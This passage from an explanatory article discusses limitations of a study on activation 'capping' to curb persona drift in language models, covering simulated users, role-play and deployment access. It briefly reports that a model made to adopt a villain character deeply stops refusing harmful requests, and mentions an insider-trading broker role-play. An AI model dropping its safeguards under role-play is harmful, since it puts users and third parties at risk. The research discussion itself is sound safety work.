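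The simulated users may also have exaggerated the drift. The user models were told that the purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior" from the other model. One of the philosophy users was a media artist who treats such talks as world-building and encourages impossible ideas. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, and the result held for three different user models, but ordinary users may push the model less hard. Ko and Geiping found that self-chat can also settle into unusual states, which is another reason to repeat the experiment with people.

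Legitimate role-play is harder to accommodate. A novelist, a language learner practising with an imaginary waiter and a player of a fantasy game all want the model to leave its default character. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that an assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model made to adopt the character more deeply does not. Capping might therefore permit shallow role-play and block the deeper kind, as it seemed to do with the insider-trading broker. A company could also turn capping off in its fiction products, but users of those products may be vulnerable too.

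None of the three models was at the frontier even when the study appeared, and the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. They list reasoning models and production use among the open problems. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, so when a model is used through an API, only its provider can add capping.
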